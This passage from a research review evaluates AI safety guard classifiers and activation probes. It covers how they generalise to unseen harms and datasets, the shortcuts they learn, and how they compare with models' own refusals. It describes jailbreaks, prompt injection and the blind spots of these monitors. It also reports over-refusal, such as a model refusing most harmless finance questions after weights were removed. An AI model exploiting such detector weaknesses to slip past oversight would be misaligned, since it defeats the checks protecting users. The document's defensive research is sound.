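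A second possible explanation is that the harmless examples taught the classifier to treat copyright as a safe subject. WildGuardMix contains harmless prompts about copyright, including one from somebody who wants to write a sequel to a favourite book for a creative writing class. If Islam and Surdeanu removed only the harmful copyright prompts, every remaining prompt on the subject was labelled safe. There was a similar problem in Bourgeade and colleagues' sexism datasets, in which racist tweets were labelled "normal". Training the classifier once with the harmless copyright prompts and once without them would show how much they contributed.

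An unfamiliar harm may also be harder to spot inside a jailbreak than in a plain request. A jailbreak is a story or set of instructions meant to get a request past a model's safeguards, and 22 of the 31 copyright test prompts use one. The share is closer to half for the other three topics. Jailbreaks can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier trained on all topics caught 24 of the same 31 prompts.

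### Did it learn higher-level signals?

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on memorised words specific to each topic, and that it learns "higher-level semantic signals associated with unsafe behavior". The first conclusion is plausible for three of the topics. For example, the classifier caught 48 of 60 fraud prompts without training on any, which would be unlikely if it needed words found only in fraud prompts.

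The experiment doesn't fully support the second half, because topics can also share words. "Steal", "illegal" and "without getting caught" could appear in requests about fraud, cyberattacks or private data. In another test, Islam and Surdeanu hid the words that the classifier had marked as unsafe with the most confidence. Hiding three words lowered the F1 of the model trained on WildGuardMix from 87.1% to 77.0% on that dataset's test prompts, and from 83.6% to 46.9% on those of another dataset, AEGIS 2.0. This is evidence, as they say, that the marked words influence the decision, but it also means that many decisions depend on a handful of words.

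A useful control would be a simple classifier that only counts words, trained on the same reduced data. If it also caught nearly all the violence prompts, explaining the result wouldn't require any higher-level signal. Roth and colleagues used random words as a similar control for descriptions of pictures.

The way the prompts were written may also give the classifier a shortcut. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic harmful prompts for every topic from the same template, which asked for requests that a language model should refuse. A different template asked for harmless requests that merely sound alarming. If the two templates produced slightly different styles, the classifier could learn to recognise the harmful prompts by their style. This would also work on a removed topic, because its test prompts were generated in the same way, but real users' requests wouldn't have that style. Nobody has shown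 that the classifier does this, but removing topics from a single dataset can't rule it out.

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a test that reduces this risk. Its developers wrote and checked the test prompts with different language models from those used for the training data, and drew up the test categories separately. For example, the training categories divide sexual content by explicitness, while the test categories divide it by consent. Both sets cover similar harms, so this doesn't test unseen topics, but the same precautions would make a test with removed topics more convincing.

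### Changing the dataset instead of the topic

Islam and Surdeanu also trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on others, so the test prompts had different sources and labellers. The table gives F1 for the 86-million-parameter version, averaged over three runs. These scores do include harmless prompts.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
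|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.6% | 75.6% | 67.6% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.1% | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| ToxicChat | 78.6% | 66.7% | 68.7% |

Replacing WildGuardMix with AEGIS 2.0 as the training data lowered the score on WildGuardMix's test prompts by 11 points, even though both datasets cover a broad range of harms. Removing disinformation, fraud or violence from the training data lowered scores by one point at most. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because only the score for the dataset swap reflects false alarms, but they suggest that an unfamiliar source can be a bigger problem than an unfamiliar topic from a familiar source.

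In the other direction, from WildGuardMix to AEGIS 2.0, the loss was only about 4 points. Overlap between the datasets may partly explain the smaller loss. Islam and Surdeanu compared the datasets' vocabulary and found that about 10% of the AEGIS 2.0 test prompts were nearly identical in wording to a prompt in WildGuardMix's training data.

Some of the loss between datasets also comes from disagreement over what counts as unsafe. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, an 8-billion-parameter guard based on Llama, which writes an argument for each label before choosing one. After training on WildGuardMix, Arbiter flagged 6% of that dataset's safe prompts but 38% of the safe prompts in AEGIS 2.0, where it missed only 8% of the unsafe ones. It could detect most of the harms, but it apparently applied a different standard from the people who labelled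 AEGIS 2.0.

Larger models seem less affected by a change of dataset. Arbiter scored 89.1% on WildGuardMix after training on it and 84.2% after training on AEGIS 2.0, a gap of 5 points instead of 11. With every topic in training, Arbiter caught 25 of the 31 copyright prompts and 48 of the 60 fraud prompts, by the same calculation as before. The much smaller classifier caught just as many fraud prompts without having trained on any. The fraud prompts that were missed are probably hard to classify, or doubtfully labelled, whatever the training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaced Arbiter's written arguments with internal ones and matched its score on nine of the 14 topics.

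### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest is a benchmark for the opposite error, flagging harmless prompts as harmful. It contains 250 harmless prompts with words that usually suggest harm, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. Islam and Surdeanu report their classifier's false positive rate and F1, which are enough to calculate its recall on these prompts. The large version of the classifier has 304 million parameters.

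| Trained on | Base: false positives | Base: recall | Large: false positives | Large: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 80.0% | 1.6% | 88.5% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 40.0% | 90.0% | 22.0% | 81.5% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 62.0% | 11.2% | 71.5% |

The large classifier wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts after training on WildGuardMix and 22.0% after training on AEGIS 2.0, although its design and size were the same. Islam and Surdeanu take the results as evidence that their method learns to judge words in context. The method clearly can learn this, but whether it does so depends heavily on the training data.

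The 1.6% is also less surprising than it seems, because Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuardMix's harmless prompts on the ten types of prompt in XSTest, such as figurative language and words with two meanings. Their instructions to GPT-4 gave the example of smashing a ball in tennis. A classifier trained on such prompts has learned from examples similar to XSTest's, even if the test questions themselves were not in its training data. AEGIS 2.0 is a better test of how the classifier handles alarming words without that kind of training.

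A classifier that relies on alarming words will also recognise some unseen harms only because they contain such words. In a test with only harmful prompts, these detections would count as successes.

Arbiter, trained on WildGuardMix, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts and caught 97% of the harmful ones. The large LEG classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed almost four times as many harmful ones. Neither result shows how either model would treat harmless prompts about a topic missing from its training data, such as the creative writing student's question about a sequel.

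### Classifiers trained for a narrower concept

Another text classifier, protectai-v2, failed completely on plain harmful requests. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that it had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes this failure to the classifier's inability to generalise to attacks published after its release.

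*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanation. It tested what seems to be the same classifier, which uses the same type of encoder as LEG. The classifier recognised 73.6% of jailbreaks but 0.0% of plain harmful requests. Its developers built it to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A plain request for help with a crime doesn't try to override anything, so it falls outside the category the classifier was built to detect, whatever the request's date.

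A second prompt injection classifier, from Deepset, flagged 99.8% of the same harmful requests. It also flagged over 96% of every other kind of attack, as a classifier that flags nearly everything would. The 99.8% would be good evidence of transfer only if the classifier's false positive rate were low.

The same paper withheld whole kinds of attack from the training data of a detector that reads a language model's activations. With plain harmful requests withheld, the detector's accuracy on them was 44.6%, compared with 71.1% when the training data included harmful requests from another dataset. This drop is much larger than LEG's on fraud or violence, but the withheld category was also much broader, covering all plain harmful requests rather than one topic among 14.

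### Nineteen guards in eight domains

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 existing guards on material from eight domains, including finance, law and computer code. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official policies. Language models with weak safeguards then wrote examples that break each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subject. The benchmark has over 100,000 items, about half of them unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7%.

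The table gives F1 for five of the guards in six of the domains. WildGuard is a 7-billion-parameter guard that Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix. Granite Guardian comes from IBM. The social media scores are for messaging.

| Guard | Social media | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 76.0% | 86.5% | 76.4% | 69.4% | 55.0% | 80.2% |
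| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1% | 90.4% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2% | 49.6% | 44.2% | 28.6% | 13.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 46.7% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 83.5% |

All except the smallest did well on cybersecurity, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught only 7.5% of the unsafe items about code. The scores also varied within domains. On items based on Instagram's rules, the guards had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues suggest that the guards' developers gave some risks too little attention.

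WildGuard's results show why recall on a new subject should be reported with a false positive rate. WildGuard caught 77% of the unsafe finance items, and its F1 implies that nearly everything it flagged there was unsafe. It caught 90% of the unsafe items about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, but its F1 was only 66.4%, which implies that barely half of the items it flagged were unsafe. If the GDPR items are evenly balanced, it wrongly flagged about four fifths of the safe ones. It seems to have detected the subject without distinguishing violations from lawful requests.

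Kang and colleagues also conclude that larger guards aren't always better, partly because the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion one (0.485 against 0.423). That higher average is poor evidence that the smaller model recognises more kinds of harm, because its precision works out at about 50% in domain after domain, which is what random guessing would give on balanced data.

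Llama Guard's average F1 across 23 categories from Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Its F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, so an early failure on a category can disappear once the developers update the model. On hate speech, however, F1 fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

Kang and colleagues didn't control what the guards had trained on, so these results don't come from a held-out experiment. A low score may mean that a harm was missing from the training data, that the guard's developers define the harm differently, or that the benchmark's categories are hard to tell apart. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) favours the last explanation for its own weak categories, harmful advice and illicit acts. Models of very different sizes had F1 scores between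 0.29 and 0.42 on both, while the stronger models reached 0.63 to 0.78 on physical harm and sexual content. If a low score comes from a difference in definitions, giving the guard the relevant rules in writing might help more than using a larger model.

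## Detectors that read a language model's activations

To answer a request, a chatbot's language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers instead of the text, so it adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the chatbot. Probes might also cope well with harms that were not in their training examples, since they may be able to draw on what the language model has read about those harms.

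### How a probe works

A language model splits a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, based on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole request. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin used the 4,096 numbers that the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, produces for the last token of the user's message.

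His main probe is a logistic regression, which computes the probability that the request is malicious:

p = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and σ again converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only three activations, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and *b* = −0.6. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.0, which gives p = 0.73, so the probe would flag the request at a threshold of 0.5.

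To train the probe, researchers run labelled prompts through the language model and record the activations. They then adjust *w* and *b*, but not the language model, so that p is close to 1 for malicious prompts and close to 0 for benign ones.

The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a request lies along it. Unlike a column in an attribute table, a single activation usually has no meaning that a person could name. The direction depends on how the labelled groups differ. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found that a probe trained on 200 examples learned almost exactly the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. Every average difference between the two groups contributes to that direction, including differences in length and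 format. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes 55 probes, each trained on a different kind of harm. The next section covers what such directions have in common.

Probes built for everyday use are more elaborate. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines activations from several layers, scores every token of the model's reply and smooths the scores so that a single high score doesn't raise an alarm.

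### Withholding a whole dataset

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email. The benign prompts come from sources such as office emails and collections of ordinary questions.

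Researchers usually test probes by cross-validation. They divide all the prompts at random into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The test prompts are new to the probe, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the probe trains on every dataset except one and then classifies the prompts in the one left out.

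| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores lower than a random benign one rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000. In a partial repeat with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the chance was 90 in 1,000 (an AUC of 0.910), so size alone didn't help.

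Some of this drop may come from the way Fomin calculated AUC. Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign and so have no AUC of their own, so he pooled the scores from all the withheld datasets. He had merged two of the 18 datasets, so the pooled scores came from 17 separately trained probes, whose scores may be on different scales. The best threshold for flagging ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Differences like these lower a pooled AUC even if each probe ranks its own dataset well.

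Results varied widely between datasets, and cross-validation would not have revealed these differences. The probe on Llama caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of one collection of ordinary instructions and 17.4% of the office emails.

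### Withholding a whole category

Fomin also withheld whole categories, which makes the test more like the case of the extortion letter. The result for plain harmful requests is in the previous section, and the table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on the other categories.

| Withheld prompts | Only their dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
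| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful category consists of only AdvBench and HarmBench, and Fomin found that their activations lie close together. When he withheld one, the probe could still learn from the other, but withholding both left no dataset of plain harmful requests to train on. Most of the remaining attacks involved some trick, such as role-play or a hidden instruction, and a probe can learn to detect tricks without learning much about harm. That this probe did so is an inference, but protectai-v2, the text classifier trained on prompt injection, also missed plain harmful requests.

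A recall of 44.6% is still well above chance, since Fomin's probes flagged only 6.8% of benign prompts from withheld datasets.

The datasets in the other attack categories probably resemble each other less, so withholding one of them already removed most of the useful examples. For example, one jailbreak dataset consists largely of role-play and similar ploys, while the other is multilingual. Accuracy on an injection dataset of emails rose by 9.9 points when Fomin withheld the other two injection datasets as well. When Fomin withheld the jailbreak datasets, four datasets of mixed attacks apparently stayed in the training data, and at least two of them contain jailbreaks. The small loss on jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a probe can recognise them without training on any.

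A comparison with Llama Guard 3 also suggests that training coverage matters a great deal. With both at a 3% false positive rate, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and the probe caught 63.9%. Llama Guard was not designed to detect indirect injections and caught 27.4% of them, while the probe caught 60.4%.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features. For Llama, the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. A probe that used these features did worse than the ordinary probe on withheld datasets, with an AUC of 0.838, but its weights are easier to interpret.

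Fomin trained this probe once on everything and once without each dataset. For feature *j*, he defined retention as

*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight after training on all the data and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset *i*. The table shows two invented features with three datasets.

| Feature | Full weight | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
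| Asks the model to ignore its instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Contains an email header | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.20 |

The first feature keeps at least 85% of its weight whichever dataset is missing. The second loses 80% of its weight without dataset B, which suggests that email headers indicated an attack only because B contained malicious emails.

Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. Llama's share was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simple check of how well each feature separates the classes would not have identified them as shortcuts.

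However, a feature with low retention can still be relevant to the concept. Six of Llama's shortcuts depended on a dataset of attempts to extract a password, which supplied nearly all the examples of that attack. A feature that detected such attempts would lose its weight without this dataset, even though it detected a real attack. Every prompt in the dataset also came with the same system instructions, so the six features may instead have responded to those, and their retention would be low in either case.

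Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the original activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. For the datasets that are entirely malicious or entirely benign, recognising the source is enough to get the label right, so a probe could score well in cross-validation by learning, for example, that office emails are benign.

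This doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the drop on withheld datasets, and Fomin doesn't claim that they did. When he removed the 14 shortcut features, average AUC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

He tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on withheld datasets, in points |
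|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a network that names the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, two versions | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of injections and fell by 34.4 on another, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect overall. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing them also removes useful evidence.

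Even testing on a source withheld from training misses shortcuts that all the sources share. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested a classifier that didn't use the language model, only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. On applications missing from its training data, it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96, because the benchmark inserts injections at predictable moments and they usually make the text longer. When position no longer predicted the label and the classifier had to tell each attack from a copy without the injection, its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. Ordinary probes still had a median AUC of about 0.9 against such copies, so they had learned something about the injections as well.

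### Probes trained on a single source

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used much narrower training data than Fomin. They took at most 500 prompts each from one malicious dataset and one benign one, and used activations from seven language models. The table gives accuracy for four of the resulting probes. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and Dolly is a similar collection.

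| Language model | Malicious training data | Same sources | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTails | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The last probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench, which is worse than flagging at random. Using larger language models didn't solve the problem. The scores also depend on the threshold, and Wang and colleagues don't report AUC, so the table doesn't show how much a different threshold would have helped.

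They then ran a naive Bayes classifier on the same datasets. It counts words and short phrases and treats them as independent pieces of evidence, as Direct Attribute Prediction does with attributes. When the training and test prompts came from the same sources, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so a language model is hardly needed to tell these datasets apart. These scores alone don't prove that the probes relied on words, since two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways.

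A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe should label these new prompts benign. GPT-4o then rephrased them so that they no longer had the form of the original requests. The table gives accuracy on AdvBench for probes trained with Alpaca.

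| Language model | Original, harmful | Harmless words, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged almost 80% of the harmless sentences that kept the old structure and only 4% of the rephrased ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn the phrasing of instructions. They also found that probes rely on alarming words, since they flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

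There is good evidence for an effect of phrasing, but the test probably exaggerates it. GPT-4o was told to replace the dangerous words with ones that look or sound like them, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A language model may well interpret "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", in which case its activations would still contain some of the original meaning.

Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether each prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset tested. AdvBench and HarmBench are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Even so, the result suggests that the models could recognise the harm and that the probes failed to use this ability, much as the last layer failed in the image networks of Santurkar and colleagues.

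### Probes that carried over to new data

Other experiments had much better results. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found a direction for harm using AdvBench and tested it on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Across 12 language models, the lowest AUC was 0.941.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. AdvBench and HarmBench were the two datasets that Fomin found close together, so the transfer was to similar prompts. The threshold also matters. Fomin's probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench's harmful requests at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would probably have caught many more, since a similar probe on the same language model had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench in a later experiment.

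Choosing a detector's threshold is difficult. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes on later versions of the language models the probes were trained on, and AUC stayed about the same. But a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The experiment varied the language model rather than the kind of harm.

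Varied training data seems to help. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used GPT-4o to write training conversations with high and low stakes. The early examples relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate a wide range of situations before writing the conversations. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that probes for high stakes and for harmful replies lost only a few hundredths of AUC on other datasets when the number of synthetic training examples fell from 590 to 80. Probes for whether a model had followed instructions lost up to 0.21, so a small training set isn't enough for every concept.

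Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probe designs failed on inputs much longer than their training examples. New designs solved this problem, but the probes also needed varied training data to work on a broad range of new inputs.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to remove easy clues from the data. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that decide the label, so a detector cannot tell them apart by length or phrasing. For example, one prompt asks which home printer can produce passable twenty pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money.

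They measured error as 1 − AUC. On a set of true and false statements, with a million labels, the error followed

*E*(*N*) = 0.15 × *N*^−0.22,

where *N* is the size of the language model in billions of parameters. Doubling the size lowers the error by about 14%. It fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. Larger models also needed far fewer labels. The smallest needed about 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its best result, and the largest only 240. The error on harmful requests also fell steadily with size, though at a different rate.

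Model size helped here but made little difference in the experiments of Fomin and of Wang and colleagues. One likely reason is that larger models represent harm more clearly, but a probe can work without using this if dataset format or phrasing already predicts the label. Another is that Wu and Wei's test prompts came from the same datasets as their training prompts, so the tests included no unfamiliar sources or unseen harms.

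Changing the prompt can also improve detection. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and took the activations at the end of that instruction. They again withheld one dataset at a time. The instruction raised AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of language model and dataset, and Llama's AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points. On HarmBench, Llama's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

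Asking the model to classify a prompt as "A" or "B", without explaining either, raised AUC almost as much as defining the classes did. On Llama, adding an irrelevant sentence or a reminder to read carefully did not help on average. The request to classify therefore seems to matter more than the definitions. David and Fomin suggest that the request makes the direction for malicious prompts more similar across datasets. On Gemma, a direction learned from the other sources separated the classes in a withheld source with an AUC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its probe already did well. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe had learned what harm is.

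### Comparison with the model's own refusals

Chatbots already refuse many harmful requests, so a probe is most useful if it catches some that the chatbot would answer. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 15 language models, using 2,248 prompts with misleading wording, such as harmless requests that contain alarming words. Nearly every detector had been almost perfect on ordinary test prompts. On the misleading prompts, the typical language model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

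To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers set each threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught. Latent Guard is a published detector that compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. It used 100 examples of each kind, while the other trained detectors used 2,000 of each.

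| Detector | What it uses | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | its reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard | activations just before the reply | 44% |
| Linear probe | activations at the end of the request | 32% |
| Word-count classifier | text | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | text | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 40% |

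The linear probe, using activations from the end of the request, did no better than the refusals or a classifier using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that a separate, small language model computes from the text). Latent Guard did clearly better than the refusals only when it used activations from just before the reply.

At that point, the language model may already have decided to refuse, so the detector could be picking up this decision instead of the harm. To check, Mishra and colleagues took two models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They computed an AUC for how well each model's detector predicts that model's refusals on these prompts, then added the two AUCs and subtracted 1. If both detectors rate only the request, they give the same scores. Since B answers exactly the prompts that A refuses, the two AUCs then add up to 1 (0.6 and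 0.4, for example), and the result is 0. If each detector follows its own model's decision, both AUCs are above 0.5 and the result is positive.

The median result for Latent Guard was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of beginning its reply with a refusal scored 0.49. Of the 38 detectors Mishra and colleagues tested, every one that beat the refusals scored at least 0.25. Such a detector is of limited use as an independent check, because it is likely to miss requests that the model shows no tendency to refuse.

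The lead of 44% over 32% is also partly an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An outside language model labelled 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, and it classed only 13 as giving harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals without a listed phrase, so a better count would put the refusals above 32%.

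Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each class had one clear advantage, on harmless requests that sound alarming. With the threshold set on these requests alone, the linear probe reading activations at the end of the request caught 47 points more harmful prompts than the refusals did. The sentence-embedding classifier, trained on the same examples, gained only 3 points. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models had refused only 4% of them. The probe's training data contained many harmless requests with alarming words, so it had learned not to flag those, but this did not extend to other unusual wording.

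## Whether different harms share one mechanism inside a language model

A probe trained on fraud and violence can flag an extortion letter only if the language model processes extortion with some of the same features it uses for the other two. Researchers have looked for shared features in a model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, and in the activations it computes for each request.

### Removing the weights behind harmful replies

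Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified the weights that a model needs to write harmful replies, set them to zero and tested what the model could still do. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B.

They gave every weight *W* the score

*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*.

Here *L* is the loss on a harmful reply, which is high when the model gives the reply a low probability, and ∂*L*/∂*W* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Removing a weight changes the loss by roughly minus its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of −0.02 has a score of −0.01, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful reply less likely.

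The researchers averaged these scores over replies to 412 AdvBench requests and selected the weights with the most negative averages. They then excluded any that were also important for ordinary instructions. This left about 40,000 to 80,000 of the model's 8 billion weights, or 0.0005% to 0.001%.

A separate classifier rated the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, usable help. A model can lower this score just by refusing more often, so the most informative tests are those with refusals disabled. In the hardest of these, removing the weights lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35.

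To find out whether different harms depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues removed the weights they had selected using one kind of harm and tested the model on another. The kinds were malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. The researchers left out requests that belonged to both kinds in a pair, such as malware that steals personal data when the pair was malware and privacy. In almost every pair, the removal substantially reduced harmful replies of the second kind. Removing the malware weights, for instance, also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while the overlap between the weights for a harm and those for trivia questions was close to zero.

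The controls support this result. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect, and removing the next-ranked weights had less effect than removing the top-ranked ones. Removing the weights most important for trivia answers reduced both factual accuracy and harmful replies, so the method can't isolate every ability.

General ability fell only slightly on most benchmarks. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by about four points in Llama and the smaller Qwen model, and scores for following instructions fell the most. But Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models often apologised before answering such questions.

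Orgad and colleagues explain this by the models' safety training, which teaches them to refuse some financial requests. They also found that, after safety training, the ability to produce harmful replies was easier to remove separately from other abilities. They compared versions of OLMo 3 that its developers had published from successive stages of training. With refusals disabled and a loss of up to 10 points on trivia allowed, the removal reduced harmful replies by 38.5% in the version trained on example replies and by 94.1% in the next version, which was trained to prefer some replies over others. The common mechanism may therefore come partly from safety training, and if so, it might not extend to a harm the model was never trained to refuse. All five harms in the transfer tests are standard targets of such training.

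### Writing harmful text and recognising a harmful request

A guard classifier has to recognise harmful requests, which is a different ability from answering them. Orgad and colleagues asked models whether requests were harmful, before and after removing the weights that produce harmful replies.

| Model | Harmful requests recognised | Harmless requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 99% | 98% |
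| Llama, after | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen (14B), before | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen (14B), after | 90% | 88% |

The models could still recognise most harmful requests, although Llama now classified 32% of the harmless ones as harmful. The weights most important for writing harmful text had an overlap of less than 4% with those most important for detecting it.

The researchers could remove harm detection from the smaller Qwen model while leaving most of its other abilities intact, but in Llama, factual accuracy and coherence declined along with detection. Llama seems to recognise harm through its general understanding of language. This is encouraging for a guard built from the whole model, but it doesn't mean that a small probe can extract the model's judgement of harm.

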